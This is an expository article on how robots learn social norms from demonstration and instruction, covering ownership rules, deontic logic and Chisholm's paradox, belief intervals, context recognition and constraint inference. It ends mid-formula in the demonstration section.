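# Teaching robots norms by demonstration and instruction, and how far the learned rules reach

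## What a norm is and what a robot has to learn

In robotics, norm learning means teaching a robot the rules of conduct that hold among the people it works with, such as which cups it may clear away, whose desk it should leave alone, and when it should keep quiet. People can teach these rules by showing the robot what to do, correcting it, or stating a rule in words. They give each lesson in one place and often about one object, so the robot still has to work out where else the rule applies.

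A small example comes from Tan, Brawer and Scassellati (2018), in *That's Mine! Learning Ownership Relations and Norms for Robots*. A cleaning robot reaches for a mug that nobody seems to be using, meaning to take it to the sink, and someone calls out, "Don't, that's Casey's!" A human listener takes this in as a single message, but the speaker has conveyed at least three things:

1. a fact about ownership: the mug belongs to Casey;
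2. a ban on this act: the robot should not pick up this mug;
3. a general rule: the robot should leave the mug alone *because* it is Casey's.

The robot has to infer the reason for the ban, and that reason determines what else the ban covers. If the ban concerns only this mug, Casey's plate can go to the sink. If it concerns Casey's things, the plate stays, but Robin's mug can go. If it concerns anybody's things, a robot sent to clear the kitchen can clear almost nothing. The robot also has to work out whether the ban still holds tomorrow, when Casey has gone home and the coffee is stale, and whether Casey, who might want the mug washed, can override it.

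Tan and colleagues ran a similar test with Baxter, a two-armed robot. A user asked it to clear a workspace, and it was about to throw away a red object when the user called, "No Baxter, that's mine!" The robot kept that object and left the other red ones alone too, having correctly predicted that they belonged to the same person. A second person then ordered it to throw away an object it had classified as the first user's. The robot refused until that person claimed sole ownership. It had applied the ban to everything it thought the first user owned, which is probably what that user wanted. But it inferred ownership from perceptible cues such as colour, which could easily go wrong in a kitchen where half the crockery is red.

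Ownership can also be hard to establish. *COOL* (2026) describes a robot that infers who owns what by watching people handle things, but its inferences remain uncertain when people borrow objects, move them or pick them up only briefly.

### Norms, preferences and values

Malle, Bello and Scheutz (2019), in *Requirements for an Artificial Agent with Norm Competence*, define a norm as an instruction to do, or not to do, an action A in a context C, provided that enough people in the community (i) follow it and (ii) demand that others follow it too. These two conditions would make the rule about Casey's mug a norm and not just Casey's wish. The context is the features of the situation that the norm depends on: the place, the time, who is there and in what role, and what is going on.

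Norms differ from preferences and habits because people demand that others follow them. Putting milk in coffee is a widespread preference, since people don't demand it of each other. Getting in line to order the coffee is a norm, because people do expect that of each other. Values such as fairness and dignity bear on a large class of actions in many contexts, whereas a norm prescribes what to do in a particular context.

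The definition does not fix how many people are "enough". When Malle and colleagues asked people which prescriptions and prohibitions applied in various everyday scenes, the eight leading norms ranged in prevalence from 94% down to 21%, so a robot that required a majority would discard some norms that people readily name. The community can also be small. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) point out in *LUDIUS*, a set of simulated tests for household robots, that norms can arise in a country, a community or a single family. For Casey's mug, the relevant community may be the six people who share the kitchen.

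Researchers disagree about whether the definition of a norm should include sanctions, meaning visible negative responses to a violation, such as a rebuke. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *NormGym*, define a norm as a sorting of behaviour into permissible and impermissible, backed by observable sanctions. Malle and colleagues leave sanctions out because a community might never have needed any to maintain a norm. The second view seems safer for a robot. If nobody in an office has touched Casey's mug for years, nobody has been rebuked for it either, and a robot that waited for a rebuke before accepting the norm would end up touching the mug and being rebuked itself.

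Both groups would agree that a norm doesn't physically stop the gripper from closing on the mug. Li and colleagues built their test around this distinction. A newcomer enters a simulated café or shop that has a hidden, deliberately arbitrary norm. The newcomer can break the norm at any time, and whoever breaks it gets a red cross for one time step. After 200 steps of watching and acting, the newcomer has to complete new tasks without a single violation. The best of the language models they tested, Claude Opus 5, managed this in 55.3% of episodes. GPT-5.6 Sol managed 44.0%, and 90.7% when the experimenters told it the norm. That model could therefore obey a known norm fairly easily, and mostly had trouble finding out what the norm was. Arbitrary norms make the test harder than an ordinary kitchen, where a model can guess many norms from what it has read about kitchens, though not one about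 a particular object like Casey's mug.

### Deontic types

Norms come in at least three deontic types. A prescription requires an action (wash up after lunch), a prohibition forbids one (don't move Casey's mug), and a permission allows one (anybody may use the blue mugs). The type changes what the robot's planner should do. In Malle and colleagues' scheme, a prescription gives the robot a goal, a prohibition stops it from pursuing one, and a permission confirms a goal it already has.

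Robot builders often simplify norms. In the system of Tan and colleagues, the general rules only forbid actions, and the robot treats anything no rule forbids as allowed. This default is sensible for handling crockery but not for handling medicines. The general rules also leave out duties, so a robot could follow all of them by standing still.

### What people do and what they demand

Conditions (i) and (ii) in the definition correspond to an older distinction in philosophy and psychology. The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri, whose account appears in *Proceedings of 1st Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence through Theory of Mind* (2025), calls a pattern of behaviour, such as a fashion, a descriptive norm if people prefer to follow it when they expect others to do so. A social norm, such as queuing, also requires the belief that other people think one *ought* to follow it. Under Malle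 and colleagues' definition, a fashion is not a norm, because nobody demands that people follow it.

A learner can get evidence of both what people do and what they approve of from the same episode. *Learning Norms via Natural Language Teachings* (2022) gives the example of a child who watches a sister share a toy and then hears their mother praise the sharing. A learner that saw only the sharing would not know whether the sister was following a rule or just felt generous.

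Language models are bad at telling norms from individual quirks. Wynn, Satija and colleagues (2026), in *Reading the Room*, placed a newcomer among language-model agents that were debating exam questions. The others shared their reasoning only with those who followed an unstated norm, such as including a certain symbol in every answer. Individual agents also had quirks that nobody enforced. With an added component for inferring norms, the newcomer learned to follow them to some extent, but it also copied the quirks, and it copied more of them as it got better at following the norm.

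Children also copy pointless actions, often because they take them for norms, but the developmental studies that Wynn and colleagues cite found that children copy less when copying has a downside. To give copying a downside for the models, the experimenters capped answers at 200 words and gave the other agents wasteful quirks, such as opening with a sonnet. The models kept copying. With Gemma 4 31B, the model that had been best at inferring norms, both norm-following and accuracy on the questions fell by more than half. These were text agents with invented norms, and Gemma 4 31B is small by current standards, so the size of the effect may not carry over to a robot. But a robot could still mistake a habit for a norm and, after watching six people take milk, start pouring milk for the seventh.

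Malle and colleagues sort the evidence from which anyone, human or machine, can learn a norm:

- Stated rules, on signs or in speech, are the most direct evidence, though people put few of their norms into words.
- Behaviour shows what is common, as when a newcomer to a cafeteria watches whether others clear their own dishes, but it rarely reveals a prohibition, since compliance usually leaves nothing to see.
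- Consequences help to separate norms from desires: everyone at an ice-cream stand would rather order at once, so their waiting in line points to a norm in a way that their eating ice cream does not.
- Approval and disapproval, such as scolding someone who cuts the line, reveal the demand itself, and the strength of the reaction gives some idea of how strong the demand is.
- Questions fill the gaps, and a robot can put them to the people around it much as travellers ask locals.

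### The vocabulary of robot learning

Engineers describe what a robot learns in a handful of standard terms, and a robot clearing a kitchen is enough to introduce them.

The *state* is a description of the situation at one moment, such as where the mug is, what the gripper holds and who is in the room. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) defines it as the smallest set of variables that, together with the robot's later inputs, determines how the system will develop. Designers leave out what they think is irrelevant. For a car that only has to find its way through a city, position, orientation and speed may be enough, and the workings of the engine can be left out. These choices limit which norms a robot can learn. If the state doesn't include who owns the mug, the robot cannot treat Casey's mug differently from an identical one next to it,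 however many lessons it gets.

An *action* is something the robot can do at a given moment, such as grasp, move, wait or speak. Roboticists also call it an "input" or "control". A *policy* is the robot's mapping from situations to actions, often written $\pi(a \mid s)$, the probability of choosing action $a$ in state $s$. *Towards a Unified Understanding of Robot Manipulation* (2025) treats finding a good policy as the common aim of reinforcement learning and imitation learning. In reinforcement learning the robot looks for the policy that collects the most reward, while in imitation learning it works from an expert's behaviour.

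A *reward function* $r(s,a)$ gives a numerical score to what the robot does, such as 1 point for each dirty plate that reaches the dishwasher. A *constraint* rules out certain states or actions regardless of their reward. The difference matters when a norm conflicts with the task. Suppose the designer discourages touching Casey's mug with a penalty of 5 points, and the mug stands in front of six dirty plates that the robot can't otherwise reach. The robot moves the mug, because it loses 5 points but gains 6. A strict constraint against touching the mug would stop the robot from moving it, however many plates were behind it.

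In the notation that Liu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, use, and leaving out a term that encourages varied behaviour, the robot looks for the policy that solves

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r(s_t,a_t)\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t c(s_t,a_t)\Big] \le \epsilon .$$

Here $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over everything that might happen, $\gamma$ is a number below 1 that makes later steps count for less, and $c$ is a cost, for instance 1 whenever the robot moves Casey's mug. With $\epsilon = 0$ the constraint is hard, and the robot may never incur the cost. With $\epsilon$ above 0 the constraint is soft, and the robot may occasionally move the mug as long as the average stays under the limit. Most people who tell a robot not to move a mug presumably mean something close to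 the hard version. Like norms, constraints can depend on context. In an example from Liu and colleagues, cars merging on a highway can leave a smaller gap in slow, dense traffic and good weather, but need a larger one when traffic is fast and the weather is bad.

A *demonstration* is a recorded or observed sequence of states and actions by someone who behaves as the robot should. For example, one of Casey's colleagues clears the table and walks round the mug, and the robot logs each step. The robot can then copy the actions directly, or it can infer the reward function that would explain them, a method called *inverse reinforcement learning*. Neither automatically yields a norm, since the colleague may have walked round the mug because it was hot. Malle and colleagues object that a robot that has learned only how to behave can report that an action was the best one available, but not whether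 the reason was a norm, a habit or convenience.

### Lessons taken too narrowly or too broadly

Every norm has a scope, the set of situations in which it applies. A robot has learned a norm too narrowly if it fails to apply it in some situation within that scope, and too broadly if it applies it in some situation outside. When the norm is a prohibition, learning it too narrowly leads the robot to do something forbidden, and learning it too broadly makes it refuse to do something harmless. When the norm is a prescription, the robot neglects a duty in the first case and performs it where nobody wants it in the second.

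*Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) gives an example of a narrowly learned rule. A robot carries coffee across a table, and the user tells it, "Don't spill on my laptop." The robot learns to keep away from the laptop. Later, a phone lies overlapping the laptop, and the robot steers clear of both. The user is satisfied and doesn't yet see that the robot hasn't learned to protect the phone and avoided it only because of where it was. The user eventually has to add, "Don't spill on my phone too," and the robot has to extend the rule to electronic devices in general.

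*CRAFT* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the broad kind with a robot that sets a glass of water beside a laptop, near the edge of the table. The person says, "Not there." The household's rule is to keep drinks away from the laptop, but the robot has never heard it, and "keep drinks away from the edge" fits the objection equally well. If the robot infers the edge rule and someone then moves the laptop to the middle of the table, the robot will refuse to use the original spot, which is now fine, but would put the glass in the middle, right beside the laptop. A single wrong guess can therefore be too broad in one place and too narrow in another, and making the robot more or less cautious overall would not fix it.

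The two errors also differ in how easy they are to find. In Zhang and colleagues' set-up, the robot gets a verdict only on placements it carries out. A robot that interprets a ban too narrowly will eventually put a glass in the wrong place and be corrected. But a robot that decides never to touch any mug gives nobody a reason to say "Don't", so it may keep leaving mugs on the table until somebody asks why.

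## How a norm is stored together with its context

A robot that has learned to leave Casey's mug alone must store when the rule applies along with the rule itself. One common format is the if-then rule, "if context C holds, then action A is forbidden", which Malle and colleagues write as $C \rightarrow \mathbb{D}(A)$, where $\mathbb{D}$ is the deontic type. The alternative is a two-place relation, $\mathbb{D}(A, C)$, which ties the action to the context, so that "forbidden" always means "forbidden in C". For a rule like "don't yell in the library", both formats keep the robot from yelling. They differ when a robot has already broken one rule and another rule specifies what it should do in response.

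### Duties that follow a violation

The philosopher Roderick Chisholm raised this problem in 1963. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contrary-to-Duty Paradox* explains it with a broken promise and an apology, but it works just as well in a kitchen. Suppose all of these are true:

1. The robot ought to leave Casey's mug where it is.
2. It ought to be that, if the robot leaves the mug, it doesn't put up a note about having moved it.
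3. If the robot moves the mug, it ought to put up a note about having moved it.
4. The robot moves the mug.

Most people would see no conflict here. The duty to put up a note is what philosophers call a contrary-to-duty obligation, one that arises only when someone has broken another. Now write $m$ for "the robot moves the mug", $n$ for "the robot puts up a note" and $O$ for "it ought to be that". The most natural translation is

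$$O(\neg m), \qquad O(\neg m \rightarrow \neg n), \qquad m \rightarrow O(n), \qquad m .$$

The mug ought to stay, and it ought to be that if the mug stays, there is no note, so there ought to be no note ($O(\neg n)$). But the robot has moved the mug, and if it moves the mug, there ought to be a note ($O(n)$). Standard deontic logic, the textbook logic of duties and permissions, has an axiom against such clashes, so these four harmless premises lead to a contradiction. Dropping the axiom makes things worse, because in the usual systems a single clash then makes everything both obligatory and forbidden, including smashing the plates.

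Writing both conditionals in the same form doesn't solve the problem. If the ban on a needless note is written as $\neg m \rightarrow O(\neg n)$, it is automatically true, because standard logic counts "if P then Q" as true whenever P is false, and the robot did move the mug. But "if the robot leaves the mug, it ought to flood the kitchen" is then true for the same reason. If the duty to put up a note is instead written as $O(m \rightarrow n)$, it follows from $O(\neg m)$ alone, but so does "it ought to be that, if the robot moves the mug, it smashes the plates". A robot reasoning this way couldn't tell the kitchen's real rule about notes from these absurd ones.

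Timing solves the problem for many repair duties. In the mug example, one duty is to leave the mug alone before the move, and the other is to put up the note after it. *Formal Ethical Obligations in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024) gives the example of an agent that ought to keep a medicine cabinet full and, if it isn't full, ought next to place an order. The study tested a duty of this kind by forcing a simulated agent into the violating state and checking whether the repair duty held from there. Timing doesn't help with an example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *A Bit More on Chisholm's Paradox*, where four things are true of a neighbourhood at the same moment: there ought to be no dogs; if there are no dogs, there ought to be no warning signs; if there are dogs, there ought to be signs; and there are dogs.

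Repair duties also differ from exceptions. In an example from *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* (2022), a parent driving a dying child to hospital ought to speed, and there is no reason to punish the parent for it. A robot that moves Casey's mug by mistake owes the note because it has done something wrong. If the robot stores both cases as "if C, then do A", it keeps no record of which one involved a violation.

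### The two-place relation and its costs

In the two-place format, the duty to put up a note is $O(n \mid m)$, meaning that there ought to be a note given that the robot has moved the mug. An early account of such duties, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces to Hansson in 1969, ranks the possible situations. Here the best has the mug in place and no note, and the next best has the mug moved and a note on the wall. A moved mug without a note and a note about a mug that never moved rank below those, in either order. A duty $O(q \mid p)$ holds if $q$ is true in all the best situations where $p$ is true.

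The kitchen's rules are now consistent, and none follows trivially from another. In the best situation overall, the mug is in place, so the robot ought to leave it there. The best situation in which the mug stays has no note, but the best one in which it has moved does.

Storing the norm this way makes it hard for the robot to get from the rule to an action. It has the rule $O(n \mid m)$ and a record that it moved the mug, but it can't conclude that it ought to put up a note, because the best situation overall still has no note in it. The usual remedy is to allow that step only when the fact is settled, meaning that nothing can now change it. This seems right for the mug, because if the robot can still put it back before Casey comes in, it should do that instead. Allowing the step from any true fact has bad results. The encyclopedia gives the example of a man who is going to kill his mother.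 If he kills her, he ought to do it gently, so the mere fact that he will kill her would give him a duty to kill her gently.

This is a strong case against the plain if-then of standard logic, but a weaker one for the two-place relation. *On Chisholm's paradox* records the reply that a stronger kind of "if" would be enough, without a two-place operator. Thomason, a philosopher at the University of Michigan, and a co-author argue that the paradox has no single solution because it combines several problems about what "ought" means.

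Robot builders can proceed before philosophers agree. *Legislating World-Model-Based Planning with Legal Reasoning* (Waldner, Kantaros and colleagues, 2026) keeps if-then rules, but a rule's conclusion holds only if no stronger rule overrides it, which allows for exceptions. A conclusion can also be an ordered list of duties, where each later duty takes effect once the robot has broken the one before. One such rule is, in effect, "stay out of the centre cell; failing that, leave it".

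The test used a simulated robot arm that pushes a cube across a grid of nine cells. In one experiment the rules changed partway through each of 400 runs, and in 152 runs this left the cube in a centre cell that was now forbidden. The arm followed the repair duty and moved the cube out by the next time step in 114 of those runs (75%). The logic worked as intended, but the arm had to estimate the cube's position from camera images, and a wrong estimate could trigger a repair that wasn't needed. In a separate experiment without the rule change, the repair duty came into force 129 times for the agent that treated the rules as binding, and in 68 of those cases (53%) the cube had never been in the forbidden cell.

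### Belief intervals

In these examples the rules themselves are known. A robot that learns norms from people has patchy and conflicting evidence about them, so it needs to store how sure it is. Sarathy, Scheutz and colleagues (2017), in *Mental Representations and Computational Modeling of Context-Specific Human Norm Systems*, attach an interval between 0 and 1 to each norm:

$$[\alpha, \beta] :: C_1, \dots, C_n \Rightarrow \mathbb{D}(A).$$

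The interval comes from Dempster–Shafer theory, a method for combining evidence that keeps evidence against a claim separate from a lack of evidence. The lower end, $\alpha$, is the support for the norm, $1-\beta$ is the support for its being false, and the gap between $\alpha$ and $\beta$ is the belief not assigned to either side. A single probability of 0.5 could mean either that the robot has no evidence about the norm or that it has plenty of evidence, evenly split. The interval is [0, 1] in the first case and [0.5, 0.5] in the second.

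Sarathy and colleagues illustrate the format using the example of a library. The centre of each interval shows how far the evidence favours the norm, and a wider interval means there is less evidence.

| Norm in the library | Interval | Centre | Width |
|---|---|---|---|
| Being quiet is obligatory | [0.9, 1] | 0.95 | 0.10 |
| Reading is permitted | [0.8, 0.95] | 0.875 | 0.15 |
| Yelling is forbidden | [0.9, 1] | 0.95 | 0.10 |
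| Talking is obligatory | [0, 0.3] | 0.15 | 0.30 |
| Talking is forbidden | [0.3, 0.6] | 0.45 | 0.30 |

The intervals for obligatory and forbidden talking are both 0.3 wide, although the paper describes the first as tight and the second as wider. They differ only in their centres, so the robot is fairly confident that nobody has to talk in a library but undecided about whether anyone is allowed to.

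When new evidence arrives, the robot takes a weighted average of its old interval and the interval that the new evidence supports by itself:

$$\alpha_{\text{new}} = p_1\,\alpha_{\text{old}} + p_2\,\alpha_{\text{evidence}}, \qquad \beta_{\text{new}} = p_1\,\beta_{\text{old}} + p_2\,\beta_{\text{evidence}}, \qquad p_1 + p_2 = 1 .$$

In the simplest case, someone who affirms the norm contributes [1, 1] and someone who denies it contributes [0, 0]. Suppose the robot gives new evidence a weight of 0.1 and starts with the interval [0.3, 0.6] for the norm "talking is forbidden". If a librarian affirms the norm, the lower end becomes 0.9 × 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.37 and the upper end becomes 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 = 0.64. If a student then denies it, the interval becomes roughly [0.33, 0.58].

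The two witnesses contradicted each other, and the interval's centre is almost back where it started, but its width has shrunk from 0.30 to 0.24. A narrow interval therefore means that the robot has heard from enough people to estimate how divided they are, not that they agree. If the librarian is the better authority, the robot can give their answer more weight.

Sarathy and colleagues tested the algorithm on survey answers from 30 people about a library and a jogging path. Four actions, including running, appeared in the questions about both places. The algorithm's intervals narrowed toward the share of people who permitted each action in each place, so it could learn that running is fine on the path but not in the library.

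In that test the algorithm always knew which place an answer was about. Sarathy, Scheutz and Malle dropped this assumption in *Learning Behavioral Norms in Uncertain and Changing Contexts*. They also moved the context from the "if" part of the rule into the deontic operator, so that a norm uses an operator such as "forbidden-in-the-library". They simulated two learners walking from a library into a boardroom. In the survey data, 42% of people permitted talking in the library and everyone permitted it in the boardroom. The learner that always knew where it was ended with the interval [0.27, 0.64] for talking in the library. The other was unsure of its location near the doorway and counted what it saw there towards both rooms. It ended with [0.57, 0.78], a narrower interval that excludes the correct value of 0.42, so misjudging its context can make a robot more confident as well as more wrong.

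The interval also doesn't record how strongly people insist on a norm. In a library, "no food" and "no fires" could both have the interval [0.9, 1]. In *A General Methodology for Teaching Norms to Social Robots*, Malle, Rosen and colleagues (2020) therefore store strength separately, on a scale from −1 for the strictest prohibition to +1 for the strictest prescription. They also store the community, the context, the action and how many people comply. A robot needs the strength to decide which norm to break when two conflict.

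### How much norms vary between scenes

All of this assumes that norms change from one scene to the next. Sarathy and colleagues tested this assumption in two experiments with online participants, using photographs of eight everyday scenes such as a library, a beach and a restaurant.

In the first, 100 people each saw four of the pictures and had a minute per picture to type actions. Some listed what one is allowed to do there, others what one is not allowed to do or is supposed to do. The researchers took the seven most-mentioned permitted actions for each scene, 56 in all. Only 5 of the 56 appeared in more than one scene.

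That result mostly shows what comes to mind, rather than extreme context-dependence. People looking at a library write "reading" and people looking at a jogging path write "running", but hardly anyone lists the many things people may do in both. The coding also treated "listening" and "listening to music" as different actions, which makes overlap rarer. Each list came from only about 17 people, because participants were divided among three questions and two sets of pictures.

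The second experiment tested permissibility directly. Another 360 people saw the same pictures, each with 14 actions, and those in the permission group judged whether each action was allowed. Seven of the actions came from the scene's own list and seven from the lists of other scenes. The permission group accepted 97.2% of a scene's own actions and 66.1% of those from other scenes. They were stricter about the library, where they accepted 43% of the actions from other scenes, than about the jogging path, where they accepted 75%.

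About a third of the permissions failed to carry over, which is too many for a robot to ignore, though most did carry over. Even that third may overestimate what people would object to. The actions imported into the library scene included filling boxes, which came from a harvest scene, and some people may have rejected it because it seemed odd there, not because anyone would mind. The experiment also can't show whether people were responding to the place, the activity or the people in a scene, since each picture fixed all three at once.

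Prohibitions seem to carry over between settings better than prescriptions do. When Malle and colleagues repeated the listing task in their 2020 paper with 80 people, 87.5% of the leading prescriptions were unique to one scene, but only 46% of the leading prohibitions were. In their follow-up, people rejected about half of the prescriptions that came from other scenes, but distinguished much less between prohibitions from the same scene and those from other scenes. This suggests that a robot in an unfamiliar place should, by default, keep obeying the prohibitions it has learned elsewhere and be slower to assume that its prescriptions still apply.

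### Recognising which norms apply

A stored norm affects what a robot does only when the robot detects the norm's context. Malle and colleagues describe two ways this could work. The robot could first recognise the whole context ("this is a library") and then load all the norms stored under it. Or individual features could each trigger their own norms, so that somebody else's phone triggers "don't touch" and a person giving a speech triggers "don't interrupt", without the robot identifying what kind of place it is in. The second account depends on the right features occurring together in the world. Nobody knows which account is true of people.

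Both can go wrong in an unfamiliar room, but in different ways. Suppose the office kitchen robot is sent to a resident's room in a care home, with a sink, a kettle and mugs along one wall and a bed along the other. If the robot matches rooms to whole contexts, the nearest match is probably a kitchen. Because it then loads the entire set of kitchen norms, that one mistake makes nearly all its behaviour inappropriate. It comes in without knocking and starts clearing up around a sleeping resident.

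If the robot goes by features, it does better at first, because the bed and the sleeping person trigger the norms about privacy and quiet. But the mug on the bedside table still triggers "take used mugs to the sink", even if the resident's tablets are in it. The robot can't distinguish a mug beside a bed from a mug beside a sink by looking at any single object in the room.

Malle and colleagues suggest using the two processes to check each other. A few features trigger a few norms, and these suggest a context. The robot then uses that context to work out what else to look for and how people should be behaving if the guess is right. In the care home, the bed would suggest a private room, so the robot could expect visitors to knock. A nurse knocking at the door would confirm the guess.

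An early attempt to get recognition working on a physical robot classified whole contexts. In *What am I allowed to do here?*, Ayub and Wagner (2020) drove Pepper, a humanoid robot, to ten places on the Penn State campus: two each of bathrooms, classrooms, libraries, offices and kitchens. At each place Pepper turned its head to film the room, then either named the type of room or said that it was new. It recognized four of the five new types as new and named the type correctly on four of the five repeat visits. A person then typed in the correct label, and Pepper asked up to three randomly chosen yes-or-no questions about which of its six actions, such as talking quietly or walking, were permitted there.

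Pepper stored the answers as belief intervals, but in a way that defeats their purpose. A single "no" about talking quietly in the first library gave [0, 0], or complete certainty. When the experimenter said "yes" in the second library, the interval widened to [0, 0.5]. In the scheme of Sarathy and colleagues, the interval would have started at [0, 1] and narrowed with each answer. The typed labels kept recognition errors out of the learned norms, and Pepper never had to act on what it had learned, so the study shows that a robot could collect norms room by room, but not that it could use them.

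Krishnamoorthy (2019), in *A Computational Framework for Norm-Aware Reasoning in Autonomous Systems*, objected that the norms of Sarathy and colleagues differ only by location, although the robot's task and the people present can matter just as much. Krishnamoorthy instead proposed a decision tree, learned from people's ratings of household scenarios, that checks one feature at a time. The tree checks danger first because it was the most informative feature. If there is danger, it then checks the location; if there is little or none, it checks the robot's task.

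The tree can return a provisional set of norms at any point, which helps when the robot can't see everything or has to act quickly. When the robot meets something new, it substitutes the most similar thing it knows. For example, a robot that has seen its owner cook in the kitchen, but never a guest, will treat the guest as the owner. That is harmless if the norm is to stay out of the cook's way, but not if the guest tells the robot to throw out the old mugs. The performance tests measured memory use and search time, not how often such substitutions go wrong.

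Robots that run on large language models start with much general knowledge about norms, but recent tests show that this helps little if they don't notice what a situation requires. *EgoNormia* (2025) tested models that handle both images and text with 1,853 multiple-choice questions about what the person in a first-person video should do next and why. The best model scored 54%, compared with 92% for humans.

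Zhao, Song and colleagues (2026), in *NormAct*, tested what models do when nobody mentions norms. They built 550 simulated scenes in which a model can reach an ordinary goal either properly or rudely, for instance by using the crosswalk or cutting across the road. GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3 Pro reached the goal in 67.4% of trials but followed the norm in only 24.7%. When the experimenters stated the rule, compliance rose to 63.8%. On tasks that called for washing used dishes or returning shared objects, the models never complied unprompted. Stating the rule about staying out of private rooms raised compliance from 0.7% to 71.3%.

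To find out what the models were missing, Zhao and colleagues gave Gemini 3 Pro different kinds of help. Without any, it complied with the norm in 21.6% of scenes. Giving it five general norms retrieved from a large database raised this only to 24.5%. Describing the relevant objects and their locations, without mentioning any norm, raised it to 67.1%, nearly as much as stating the rule did (70.4%). So the model apparently already had the norms but failed to pick out the features that should have triggered them.

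That comparison probably overstates somewhat how well the descriptions work. People wrote them, and a person who mentions that the tap is running has already picked out the relevant detail for the model. Also, no one separately checked that the retrieved norms were relevant. A fairer test is to have a machine pick out the details. Zhao and colleagues trained a small model to write a short hint from the goal and a picture of the scene, and with these hints Gemini's compliance rose to 50.2%. When the small model was given only the goal, compliance fell to 36.7%, and Gemini reached its goal in 31.6% of scenes instead of 74.2%.

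## Inferring permitted and forbidden actions from demonstrations

Obeying a prohibition usually involves no visible action. A robot that watches the office kitchen for a week sees people wash plates, fill the kettle and take milk from the fridge. It doesn't see anyone move Casey's mug, which is forbidden, or carry the plates to the sink one at a time, which is just inconvenient.

A demonstrator may leave out an action because it is forbidden or merely because it is inconvenient. A rebuke would show which, but people rebuke each other only after a violation, and a good demonstrator doesn't commit any. A robot that learns from demonstrations alone therefore needs an assumption about why an action is missing. Its prohibitions will be far too broad if it treats every missing action as forbidden, and it will have none if it treats them all as merely inconvenient.

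Malle and colleagues treat uniform behavior as a clue to a norm, along with what people give up to comply. The people at the ice-cream stand wait in line in much the same way but eat their ice cream in many different ways. Learning algorithms use cruder forms of both clues.

### Treating everything unseen as forbidden

Scheutz and Little, in *Using Simple Deontic Constraints for Fast Norm-Conforming Reinforcement Learning*, rely on uniformity and take the most cautious line about missing actions. Their robot watches people who follow the norms and sorts actions as follows:

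1. The first time it sees somebody act in a given state, it records that action as obligatory there.
2. If it later sees somebody do something else in the same state, it reclassifies both actions as permitted.
3. It treats any action it has never seen in that state as forbidden, unless someone tells it otherwise.

If two shoppers walk from a supermarket's entrance to the shopping baskets by different routes, the robot learns that two actions are permitted at the entrance. At every other point on the two routes it has seen only one action, so it treats that action as obligatory. When it later practises the task, it needs trial and error only at the entrance, to find out which route is shorter. If the demonstrators broke no norms and every action has its intended effect, the robot cannot break any norms while practising. If one shopper took a good route to the baskets and a poor one to the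 checkout, and another did the reverse, the robot can combine the two good halves and do better than either shopper.

Scheutz and Little tested this in a simulated supermarket, a grid of 19 by 23 positions (437 in all) with twelve monitors that detect violations such as shoplifting, bumping into people and leaving a cart unattended. The demonstrator was a program that had learned to fetch a basket by reinforcement learning over 2,500 practice episodes, losing 50 points for each violation. After 1,000 of the demonstrator's walks, the robot had found an obligatory action for 278 of the 349 positions where it had anything to learn (80%).

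Few of those 278 can be norms by Malle and colleagues' definition. Supermarkets don't require customers to step north rather than east beside the cereal, for example. The demonstrator was an optimised program that nearly always made its best move, so its habits look like obligations. Scheutz and Little acknowledge that an "obligatory" action may just be the best one available and a "forbidden" one may just be a poor choice. Human shoppers wander about more, so demonstrations from them would turn many of these obligations into permissions.

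With the constraints, the robot fetched the basket nearly every time from the start of practice, while an ordinary reinforcement learner needed about 1,500 episodes to do well. But the comparison leaves out the practice needed to produce the demonstrations, which came from an agent that had already trained for 2,500 episodes. It would be fairer in a real supermarket, where people shop anyway and the robot only has to watch.

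The difference in violations matters more for norms. The norm learner committed no violations, while a reinforcement learner practising the full shopping trip could commit more than 50 in an early episode, because it learns which actions are forbidden by trying them.

Scheutz and Little also tried inverse reinforcement learning on the basket task. It recovered a reward function similar to the demonstrator's, with a large reward for reaching the basket and a small penalty for each step, but it took about 50 hours. They conclude that the method is impractical for anything much harder. However, 50 hours is very slow for a grid of 437 positions, so their implementation may be partly responsible. Like Malle and colleagues, they object that the method gives the robot no rule to cite.

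The guarantee against violations holds only while every action succeeds. If somebody jostles the robot into a position that no demonstrator visited, it has no permitted action and doesn't know how to get out. The robot also has to assume that everybody it watches follows the same norms. In an example from Malle and colleagues, a learner that watches a classroom and applies the students' norms to everyone would conclude that the teacher is violating them. Conversely, if the states of Scheutz and Little's robot don't record who is acting, seeing Casey pick up Casey's mug once would lead it to conclude that anyone may pick up the mug.

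Rules about single grid positions are also useless in a supermarket with a different layout. Scheutz and Little therefore added a second algorithm, which looks for requirements that different shopping trips have in common. They gave it two trips, one for chicken and one for lettuce. The algorithm lists the locations that both shoppers visited, in order, and compares what was true of the shoppers at each shared location with what was true at the next. Before one such location neither shopper has a basket, and afterwards both do, so the robot hypothesises

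$$\mathbf{F}\,\mathbf{O}\;\text{has}(\text{agent}, \text{basket}),$$

where $\mathbf{F}$ means "at some future time" and $\mathbf{O}$ means "it is obligatory that". In the same way, it derived obligations to have something in the basket, to pay, and to be at the exit. It can also keep the order, so that the rule becomes "get a basket and, some time after that, pay".

These rules no longer mention positions, and they are short enough for a robot to use when explaining its actions ("I had to pay before leaving"). But only paying is clearly a norm. A basket is a convenient way to carry things, and a shopping trip ends at the exit. If both shoppers had bought milk, the robot would have derived a duty to buy milk. Further trips with other shopping lists would eliminate the milk rule, but not the basket rule if everyone takes a basket.

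### Inferring a ban from a costly detour

The robot can distinguish forbidden actions from inconvenient ones by considering how attractive each option is. If people keep passing up an attractive option, something is probably stopping them, but they may pass up an unattractive one simply because it is inconvenient.

Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turned this idea into a calculation. The robot must already know what the demonstrators want, in the form of a reward function, and it looks for the constraint that makes their behaviour least surprising. The calculation assumes that people usually choose good routes but sometimes choose poor ones, with the probability of a route $\xi$ proportional to $e^{R(\xi)}$, where $R(\xi)$ is its total reward. For a set $\mathcal{D}$ of independent demonstrations and a set $C$ of forbidden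 states or actions,

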